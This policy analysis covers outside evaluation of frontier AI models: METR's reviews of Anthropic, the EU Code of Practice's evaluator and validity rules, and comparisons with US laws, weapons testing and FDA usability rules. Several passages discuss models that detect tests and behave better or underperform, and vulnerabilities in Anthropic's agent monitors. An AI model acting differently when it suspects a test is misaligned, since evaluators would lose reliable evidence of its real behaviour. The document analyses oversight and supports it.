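Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also doubts that METR would meet the independence rules that bind accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

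The point about authority is correct, and METR made a similar one earlier in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which said that METR had not meant to claim that it audited companies or provided meaningful oversight. The charge of excessive friendliness is harder to judge. METR has published several conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, but a reader can't know what a more distant evaluator would have concluded from the same evidence. Cotra's remedy is to publish the evidence so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are too gentle, but the redactions weakened that safeguard.

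Each company has less power over an evaluator that works with several at once. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents that the companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

Laws and codes can also reduce this dependence. For example, the EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluators in some cases. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for strong "safe harbor" provisions for testers without an invitation. These would protect people who test a product in good faith from lawsuits or losing their accounts.

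### Consultation, pay and the right to speak for others

A provider might invite affected groups only after settling the questions, the pass mark and the release date, and then mention them in its announcement. The best way to detect this kind of token consultation is to ask whether the groups could change anything. In Singapore they could: Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, and the organisers accommodated the request. The election office could go further and let the charity add questions, see the results before launch and object publicly if the office ignores it.

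People who take part in testing do work that companies profit from. IMDA plans to turn its participants' prompts into benchmarks, which developers can use to improve their products, and it encourages ordinary users to volunteer for similar research. Its 2026 challenge gave prizes to the top participants, but prizes alone leave everyone else unpaid. Paying everyone need not be expensive. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, half a day from all 54 experts would have cost about £2,600, though specialists could reasonably ask for more. A university or public fund could pay participants so that they don't depend on the provider for the money.

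A more basic objection is that nobody elected these groups. A charity for former prisoners may have firm views about voting rights that many former prisoners don't share, and its donors may influence which complaints it makes. The objection is strong when a group claims to decide for others how much harm is acceptable, but weaker when it reports facts the office can check, such as that three clients missed an election after reading a chatbot's answer. A group that claims a mandate should say how it consulted its members and who funds it, and the office should hear from more than one such group. The provider's staff are also unelected, and they make these choices alone if outsiders take no part.

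### What outside testing has changed

The clearest change to a safeguard followed a test of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) reported in March that the test had found several new vulnerabilities and that some had since been fixed. None of the vulnerabilities seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff saw even a redacted version, so the public cannot check how large the improvement was.

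METR's work has also affected published claims. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question, and called the statement inaccurate. It dropped the criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. The correction was small and did not change the verdict on risk.

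A more important discrepancy came to light in November. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Without an outside reader of the private version, the public would have seen only the more confident wording.

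None of these evaluations is known to have stopped or delayed a release. The AI Democracy Projects tested models that were already available, and METR reviewed Opus 4.6 after its launch. Kim and colleagues cite research that found AI audits seldom lead to accountability, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and learn little about the organisation behind it. It is also hard to trace a change to its cause, because companies that fix a fault rarely say who found it. Providers could make this easier by publishing a list of outsiders' findings that states how and when they responded to each one.

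## What the EU Code of Practice requires

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed to the review. In the European Union, the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice set out when developers of the most advanced models should bring in outside evaluators and how closely tests should match real use.

### Legal standing and scope

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause significant harm across the EU, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate such a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, deliberately try to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. Article 55 does not specify how realistic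 the tests must be or who must run them. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that a code of practice under Article 56 supplies such details.

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to show it in some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission's AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the benefit to signatories a presumption of conformity, which is stronger than what the Code offers.

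The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. The safety chapter matters only to companies with a model in the systemic-risk class. Its drafters had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

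The chapter deals only with systemic risks. Every signatory with such a model must assess four of them: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also consider other risks, such as those to democratic processes, and decide whether they are systemic. If a European town used a chatbot like the county election office's, the provider of the underlying model would have to assess whether the model could manipulate voters on a large scale, but the chapter would not require it to check whether the model gives the correct closing time for the polls.

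### Duties, examples and recitals

The Code contains both duties and suggestions, which are easy to confuse. The words "Signatories will" create a duty for those who sign. Recitals, in which signatories only "recognise" something, help to interpret the duties but don't add any. Items that follow "such as" or "e.g." are examples, which a company may replace with something else. Items that follow "including" are the minimum required, as the glossary defines the word.

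The chapter's qualifiers affect what an evaluator can insist on. Companies must give evaluation teams the system prompt where that is appropriate for the risk and the method. The chapter gives at least 20 business days only as an example of a testing period that is appropriate for most risks and methods, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test.

### What became of "representative model evaluations"

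Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the Code, which went through three drafts in the eight months before its publication. One clause shows how the drafters dealt with the representation of both uses and people.

In the first draft, of 14 November 2024, the clause was titled "Diverse evaluations & generalisation". Evaluations had to match the planned use of a model "with all its variety", and tests of a multilingual model might go beyond English to reflect Europe's diversity. The clause did not mention participation, but two neighbouring clauses, one on general evidence about risks and one on open-ended red-teaming, mentioned civil society and academia.

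In December 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues) covered both realistic testing and who should take part in it, under Measure 10.6, "Representative model evaluations & generalisation". Signatories would commit to tests that match a model's expected use. Tests of a multilingual model would take account of major European languages as far as they were relevant to the risk, and the same applied to images and other kinds of input. To help with this, the draft encouraged, but did not require, companies to involve "expert or lay representatives" of civil society, academia and other groups. Oddly, the fallback was firmer. If the people affected were not available, companies would commit to looking for the best people to represent their interests and consulting them.

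It made sense to combine realistic testing with the question of who should take part. For example, a company that wants to know how Polish pensioners use its chatbot could reasonably ask an association of Polish pensioners, whose members would also notice if the test questions were very different from the ones they ask.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Its general commitment on risk analysis still committed companies to considering the context in which people might use a model (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). That commitment does not mention representatives, though the drafters' statement of principles continued to encourage civil society and academia to help collect evidence. Language tests were still in dispute, and *Key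 Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed that companies test only the languages they claim to support.

The final text separated the parts again.

| Part of Measure 10.6, December 2024 | Place in the final text, July 2025 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations match the expected use | Appendix 3.2 | Duty |
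| Tests take account of major European languages | Absent from the rules on evaluations | None |
| The same applies to every kind of input the model supports | Measure 3.2, for the kinds relevant to the risk | Duty |
| Expert or lay representatives take part | Recital (e) | Signatories recognise its importance |
| Companies use participatory methods | Measure 3.1 | Optional example |
| Companies seek out people to represent those who are unavailable | Absent from the rules on evaluations | None |

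The final Code treats participation much as the first draft did, as one of several ways to gather background information. Measure 3.1 lists lay interviews, community consultations and similar methods last of eight options, after web searches, literature reviews and market analyses. These methods can still affect the tests, because companies have to use the background information when they design their evaluations. But a company could gather all of this information from the web and experts, without consulting any affected people.

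The rule for the period after release is slightly stronger. Under Measure 3.5, companies must consider a list of monitoring methods that includes frequent dialogue with affected groups. A company that considered such dialogue and chose other methods would still comply.

### Matching the expected use

Appendix 3.2 has a narrower purpose than Measure 10.6 had. Its rule on elicitation is meant to stop companies from underestimating a model. Companies must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. They must also match the context in which it is expected to be used, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". They work out this context from the products they plan or are considering, and from known products built on similar models. The example of scaffolding and tools comes more from the second draft's clause on models as parts of larger systems than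 from Measure 10.6.

Suppose a company plans to sell a model as a coding agent that can run commands and work for hours. If it tests the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks in a chat window without tools, it will miss much of what the agent could do and will not meet Appendix 3.2.

It is less clear whether "use context" also covers users and languages. The glossary does not define the phrase, and scaffolding and tools are only examples. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, so an evaluator could argue that a model sold across Europe needs safety tests in other languages as well as English. The duty to match attackers supports this, because an attacker can easily switch languages, as the participant who succeeded in Khmer did in Singapore's 2026 exercise.

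A company could reply that the drafters considered a language rule and removed it. It could add that language does not always matter, since the chatbots that de la Fuente and colleagues tested refuted misleading claims roughly as well in Spanish as in English. The evaluator's reading seems to me better for safety, but the text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

Under the second draft, a company that only licensed a model to others would have had to make each licensee test the model inside a system like the one the licensee planned to run. Appendix 3 contains no such duty, so the matching rule does not cover products that the provider neither knows about nor has in mind.

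Companies also have to report how the systemic risks with safeguards in place compare with those of the fully elicited model, since a safeguard might fail.

### External validity in the Code

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have external validity, along with internal validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines external validity as the quality that lets results serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company may show it by, for example, describing the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world.

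A company can describe how its test conditions differ from actual use without removing the difference. For example, it could accurately report that it tested a model through the developer interface while its customers use the app, but not say how far the results apply to the app. Wang and colleagues found some large gaps between the two.

A forecast is better evidence if someone later checks it against real use, and another part of the chapter gives companies a reason to collect such evidence. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and the chapter gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what to consider. OpenAI has a record of how accurate its forecasts from replayed conversations were. Those forecasts mostly concerned everyday misbehaviour, but a similar record for systemic risks would give a company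 some basis for choosing its margin.

The second draft of the Code called for 75% of the evaluations in a company's report to show high internal and external validity. The third draft dropped all such indicators. The change probably did little harm, because the second draft set no clear threshold for deciding which evaluations qualified.

The chapter also addresses evaluation awareness. Companies must minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and the glossary's definition of deception includes detecting a test and underperforming. The external validity requirement covers a model that behaves better than usual because it suspects a test, since the result would be a poor proxy for its behaviour in use.

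### Independent evaluators before release

Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own tests. An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. A company may pay its evaluators, and the definition doesn't limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client.

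Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. They also need sound information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they have to see. For evaluation teams in general, the chapter mentions a doctorate, a published test method or three years' work in the field as signs of expertise.

The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

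A company does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it already considers acceptable. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur, must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless increases), and must have no known feature that materially adds to the risk. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it normally can't use a rival's closed model. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship probably would not.

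The other exemption is for a company that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. One suggested way to search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the chapter does not specify how large the allowance should be, and a company that offered poor terms might attract few applicants.

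Neither exemption covers a company that finds an outside evaluator but gets no result. One evaluator has already declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

### Access and publication after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. The evaluators should get the most capable version, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought where these are available. Models that are similarly safe or safer are also exempt from this requirement. The company must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators and may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

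The company also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, break the rules on user data, endanger public safety, use their findings as a threat, or ignore the company's published disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the finding would materially increase the systemic risk.

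The second draft had suggested a 60-day wait before publication, so the change on that point favoured evaluators. However, they lost a target of receiving access within 30 days of asking.

These protections are written for evaluators the company has given access. They do not clearly cover people who test a product without applying for access, as election officials did in 2024, or evaluators who test a model before release. The second draft would have guaranteed pre-release evaluators protection from retaliation and the ability to report their results independently, but Appendix 3.5 includes neither. The company sends any available reports from these evaluators to the AI Office with its own report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

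The limit on delay may also not apply to reviews of a company's documents, such as METR's spring 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, because Measure 3.5 concerns access to models.

### Expertise without representation

None of these rules requires evaluators to resemble the people a model affects or to have a mandate to speak for them. A charity for former prisoners, for example, would probably lack the necessary technical experience unless it joined with a university laboratory. Recital (e) recognises the importance of involving representatives of civil society in understanding a model's effects, but the commitments do not require companies to involve them.

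For most of the mandatory risks, this is a sensible choice. Judging whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen takes a microbiologist, and a sample of the public would add little. But whether manipulation succeeds depends on the person as well as the model. If well-educated volunteers resist a model's arguments, that is weak evidence that lonely or frightened people would too. An evaluator could cite the external validity requirement to demand more varied participants.

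The chapter suggests avoiding biased labels by hiding the test conditions from annotators or reporting how often they agree. Both are good practice, but the choice of annotators also matters, because similar people can agree often and still miss an objection that others would have raised.

Discrimination would have been the strongest reason to involve affected groups. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory would treat as systemic. In the final text, non-discrimination is one of many concerns a company considers when it draws up its own list of possible risks. Outside evaluators have to test for discrimination only if the company concludes that the risk is systemic.

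### Objections from industry

Providers questioned from the start whether the Code should require outside evaluators. The first draft called for independent expert testing before release, and The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such audits. Notes to the second draft record that providers considered the field of evaluators too young, feared a de facto pre-approval procedure, and thought outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted mandatory testing.

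The drafters responded by listing the cases in which a company would need an outside assessment. They also clarified that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations and that the results would be due only when the model went on the market.

The complaints continued after the third draft. Industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that the Code should encourage these assessments but not require them. It objected more generally to provisions that went beyond the Act or drew on the limited resources available for managing risk.

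Evaluators are scarce, since few organisations could supply even the small team that METR used to assess Anthropic in autumn 2026. But the Code largely answers this objection by exempting companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one, and the supply is unlikely to grow if no company has to use evaluators. The fear that the Code creates a hidden approval procedure looks exaggerated, because an evaluator's bad verdict does not block a release. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, then reports whether and how outsiders' findings informed the decision. The objection that the Code goes beyond the Act is stronger legally, but a company that accepts it can decline to sign and show compliance in another way.

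### Objections from civil society

Civil society groups objected to the third draft in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025). They thought the duty was too weak because external assessment covered only systemic risks that the providers had themselves identified. The final text requires providers to include the four mandatory risks, so the objection does not apply to those, but it still applies to most threats to fundamental rights.

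The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the safeguards in that draft had been "considerably diluted" since the first, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from independent assessment.

One argument for the final text is that a short list of severe risks lets scarce evaluators concentrate on possible catastrophes, and that other EU laws deal with discrimination and privacy. The chapter's recitals describe those laws as complementing the chapter. The argument is weaker when the fault lies in the model itself, because every company that builds a product on the model would then have to find the same fault separately.

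Partnership on AI wanted later versions of the Code to give more detail about external evaluations. This detail is needed because the rules repeatedly rely on the word "adequate" to describe the number of evaluators and their qualifications, access and time.

### Applying the Code

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

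Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be well placed to agree on what makes an evaluator adequately qualified or a test close enough to the expected use. For companies that need a starting point, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows how a hypothetical developer might write down its procedures. It draws mainly on the third draft of the Code, and METR says it has not had the document checked for legal compliance.

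Some of the Code's requirements can be compared with existing practice. Anthropic's published criteria for outside evaluators are close to the Code's definition of independence. OpenAI checked its replay software against real traffic and measured the error, rather than only describing the test environment. Evidence of this kind could support a claim of external validity.

The AI Office can examine test conditions more closely than the public can. In each model report, a company must describe how it expects people to use the model, what it assumed about the products built on the model, and how it ran its evaluations. It must also supply the system prompt and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks for them.

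Five samples may be enough to show that a test consists of exam questions when users would write half-finished emails, but they are too few to estimate how often something goes wrong. If a fault affected one test case in ten, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time, so the AI Office would need to ask for more. The AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, so outside scientists who want to repeat the check depend on what the companies publish.

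## Related rules in AI, medicine and weapons testing

The Code of Practice covers a few companies and the most serious risks of their models. Other rules apply to a rail operator that ranks job applicants with AI, or to a developer that sells only in the United States. These rules differ on whether test conditions must match real use, whether test participants must be representative, whether outsiders must take part, and whether the rule is binding. Two older American systems, for weapons and for medical devices, go further than any of the AI rules on test conditions and participants.

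### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary risk management framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" (Measure 2.3) and document the limits on how far their results generalise (Measure 2.5).

Measure 2.2 calls for evaluations with human subjects to be "representative of the relevant population", so it does not apply to benchmarks without participants. Measure 1.3 recommends regular assessments by independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a company can follow it using only its own staff. It also recommends consulting users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which, read literally, lets a company that tolerates more risk consult fewer people.

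NIST's accompanying Playbook is more specific. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the US privacy group EPIC, lists the Playbook's suggested actions, which include testing systems in "non-optimized conditions" and documenting how the test setting differs from the place of use. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the Playbook, according to the Playbook's *Manage* page.

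Two newer NIST drafts are also voluntary. The first, from January 2026 and announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), covers benchmarks that run without human participants. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, sets out a four-stage method for building a custom assessment around an organisation's own goals. It is closer than the January draft to the context specification that Holmes and colleagues propose.

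### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which it defines largely by their use. The Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so the rail operator's tool would fall under these rules if the railway were in the EU. A chatbot that tells voters when the polls close probably would not be covered.

In the text adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose. Article 10(4) requires data sets, including test data, to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use. If the railway were in Portugal, testing only on old applications to German software companies would not be enough.

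These duties concern data more than people. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the training and experience that the tool's users can be expected to have. It does not require the provider to test the tool with recruiters who have 200 applications to get through, although the "Context Brief" for the rail operator identified time pressure as a cause of harm.

Article 60 allows but does not require providers of many high-risk systems to run such trials in real conditions. The provider needs a plan approved by the national authority and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. A trial can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These requirements protect the participants but do not ensure that they are representative.

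Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may check their own compliance. Outside bodies take part in assessing some biometric systems and products, such as certain medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws.

The Act also covers general-purpose models put to a high-risk use. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The duty to test therefore falls on the organisation that knows the system's purpose, though it may know very little about the model.

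The duties in Articles 9 and 10 do not apply yet, because an amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish technical standards, and that companies that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the law. How closely test data must match the setting of use will depend a good deal on those standards.

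### State laws and the G7 code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess those risks. The company must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved when it releases a new model, though it could comply by disclosing that it used none.

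However, a promise in the framework is legally binding, because the company must comply with what it has published. If the company promises that outsiders will test every new model and they don't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. The law has no rule on realistic test conditions or representative participants.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it does not require outside evaluation. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

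The G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, calls for internal and independent external testing of advanced AI systems, with red-teaming as one method. It sets no standard for how closely a test should resemble real use, but it encourages developers to publish the domains in which using a system is appropriate or inappropriate.

### Operational tests of weapons

US law distinguishes the tests that help engineers develop a weapon from the test that shows whether soldiers can use it. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users".

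The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* explains that realism involves typical operators and maintenance crews, test articles that represent the production model, an adequate imitation of the enemy threat, and tests of a mission from beginning to end.

A second provision, the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, bars a major weapon system from going beyond a small initial production run until the test is complete. Computer modelling or simulation alone does not count as the test. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that a developer may release a model to only a limited number of customers until evaluators have studied how those customers use it. Benchmarks and replayed conversations would not be enough to meet this rule.

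The manufacturer has little control over the test. The Director must approve the plan and its funding in advance, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do when the weapon is in combat. The test is independent even though the weapon programme pays for it from its own budget. The Director's report goes to the defence committees of Congress exactly as the Secretary of Defense received it. The Secretary may attach comments but, unlike Anthropic with METR's assessment, may not redact anything.

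The law still leaves the Pentagon a good deal of freedom. Production must wait for the Director's report, but the report need not be favourable. The law also allows for a weapon to enter operational use before the report is ready, in which case the Director must submit the report as soon as practicable.

### Medical devices and the minimum of 15 users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses a similar problem with medical devices, which can work correctly and still injure patients if nurses misread the screen. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) recommends how manufacturers should design and test devices to prevent such errors. The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, but *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), by the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the expectations for testing with representative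 users did not change.

The 2016 text sets four criteria for the final test. The participants should represent the intended users and perform every critical task, the user interface should represent the final design, and the test conditions should be realistic enough to represent actual use. FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Groups are distinct if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device, or if they do different tasks with it. Nurses and patients who use the same pump would be two groups, so the test would need at least 30 people.

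Several of the more detailed rules would improve tests of chatbots. Manufacturers should not use their own employees as participants, except in rare cases. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait long enough before the test to forget some of it. Testers should not ask them to think aloud, because people don't do that when they use a device alone. If participants make dangerous errors, a manufacturer that proposes clearer instructions must show with new data that those instructions work.

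Fifteen people are enough to find common faults in a design, but too few to measure how often errors happen. If a fault affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of 15 participants will run into it is about 96%. If it affects one user in 100, the chance is only 14%. Even if none of the 15 makes a mistake, the true error rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). The FDA partly makes up for this by having manufacturers identify dangerous tasks beforehand, including rare ones, and put them in the test. The election office could do the same by having every participant find out what to do about a spoiled ballot.

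The guidance is not binding, but many devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale, and the agency may ask for human factors evidence. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) describes what to submit, depending on the risk. A manufacturer that ignores the recommendations has to persuade the reviewers in some other way.

### The rules compared

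| Rule | Must test conditions match use? | Must the people involved be representative? | Must outsiders take part? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended for tests with human subjects | No, internal experts can be enough | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for the test data | The data must represent the people concerned, but no user trial is required | Only for some systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
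| EU Code of Practice | Yes, at least for scaffolding and tools | No | Yes, with exemptions | Only on companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No, but large developers must disclose how far they were involved | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | Yes, from January 2027 |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Not specified | No | Recommended | No |
| US weapons law | Yes, realistic combat conditions | Yes, typical military users | Yes, an official independent of the buyers and the manufacturer | Yes |
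| FDA human factors guidance | Recommended | Recommended, with at least 15 people per user group | No, but the FDA may review the results | No, though it influences permission to sell |

The AI rules that bind companies specify little about who should take part in testing, and the one AI rule that calls for representative participants is voluntary. Among the rules in this section, only weapons law combines realistic conditions, typical users and independent oversight in one binding requirement.

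### What made the older rules workable

A weapon or a medical device is a fairly fixed product by the time of its final test. The 500th pump off the production line is the same as the one the nurses tried, and the manufacturer knows if it has changed the screen. An AI model, however, can change while its name stays the same, as ChatGPT-5 did. AI companies could keep versions fixed, so the obstacle is mostly commercial.

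The older rules also depend on knowing who will use a product and for what. The army decides who operates a radio and trains them. The manufacturer of an insulin pump can list the people who will use it and the dozen or so things they will do with it. A general-purpose model has no such list, and better regulation would not supply one, because the model is not made for particular users or purposes. If a provider chose 20 kinds of task, ten languages and three interfaces, it would have 600 combinations to test, and 15 sessions for each would come to 9,000 sessions for a single version of the model.

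Someone also has to be able to refuse the product. The Pentagon can decline to buy a weapon, and the FDA can keep many devices off the market, but most AI developers can release a model without anyone's permission. Governments could change that, as the EU has begun to do for high-risk systems, and a large customer such as a health service could demand evidence before it buys.

Finally, an AI model can learn to behave better when it detects a test, even if no one intended it to. A pump does not do this, and Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests only because engineers had programmed them to.

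The election office's chatbot comes much closer to meeting these conditions. It has one purpose and two or three main groups of users, and the office can refuse to launch it. The office could follow most of the FDA's advice by testing with 45 volunteers: 15 English speakers, 15 Spanish speakers and 15 people who use screen readers.

### Stated boundaries with evidence

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that regulators require a defined scope even for systems that don't naturally have one. They start by noting that an evaluator can assign a probability to every message users might send without having evidence for those probabilities. Future messages may not follow them, because what people type depends on their choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the work they are doing. Unless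 the evaluator can justify the link between the test and future use, an average benchmark score guarantees nothing about that use.

In a workflow with clear limits, the evaluator may be able to justify the link between the tests and actual use. In other settings, tests of particular scenarios can support narrower claims. Mukundan and colleagues therefore want regulators to require explicit boundaries for tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence connecting the tests to each boundary. These boundaries resemble the operational design domain of an automated car, but someone must also prove that the system works within them.

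The evidence would go into a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of each claim that a decision depends on. The provider would supply evidence of what the model can do and where it fails. The organisation using the model would show that this evidence applies to its own setting. An independent assessor would be warranted when the consequences are severe, the assumptions are disputed, or the organisation's incentives make its own review hard to trust.

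Their main example is an employer that automatically rejects applicants whom a model predicts will leave within a year. The model predicted well for people the company had already hired, but managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence, which the model never measured. Mukundan and colleagues would make the employer drop that claim and stop rejecting applicants automatically until evidence shows that the predictions hold for all applicants and that rejecting people on this basis improves recruitment. The employer could use the model only for what the evidence supported, and would have to check again after a change of model, population or workflow.

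### How the proposal fares against the older cases

Weapons law already limits the Director's conclusions to what was tested. The Director reports whether the results confirm that the "items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable, so the conclusion does not cover a later model with a different radar. Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer that decides not to design for people with, say, poor eyesight should likewise explain in the labelling what abilities a user needs.

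Narrow medical AI also fits, as in Mukundan and colleagues' example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and specialists can mark the same photographs for comparison. Good results support using the software to detect the disease in such photographs, but using it to guide treatment at a particular clinic needs separate evidence.

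The proposal needs changes for general-purpose models, because separate evidence for each boundary can miss a failure that occurs only when conditions are combined. The chatbots that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, for example, did much worse in Spanish, but only on ordinary voting questions. A provider could have shown separately that its model handled Spanish and that it handled voting questions, and still have missed the problem. Regulators would have to ask for evidence on the combinations that matter most, since nobody can test all of them.

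Past conversations are also more useful than the argument implies, at least for predicting everyday failures. Mukundan and colleagues are right that a record of old conversations cannot determine what users will write next. OpenAI's forecasts from such records guarantee nothing, but they were usually close enough to help a developer. The largest error came mainly from the replay software, which supports including interfaces and tools in the list of boundaries.

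That list does not include the safeguards in place during the test or whether the model recognised that it was being tested. A provider could state all six boundaries accurately, test within them, and still report behaviour that the model does not show in real use.

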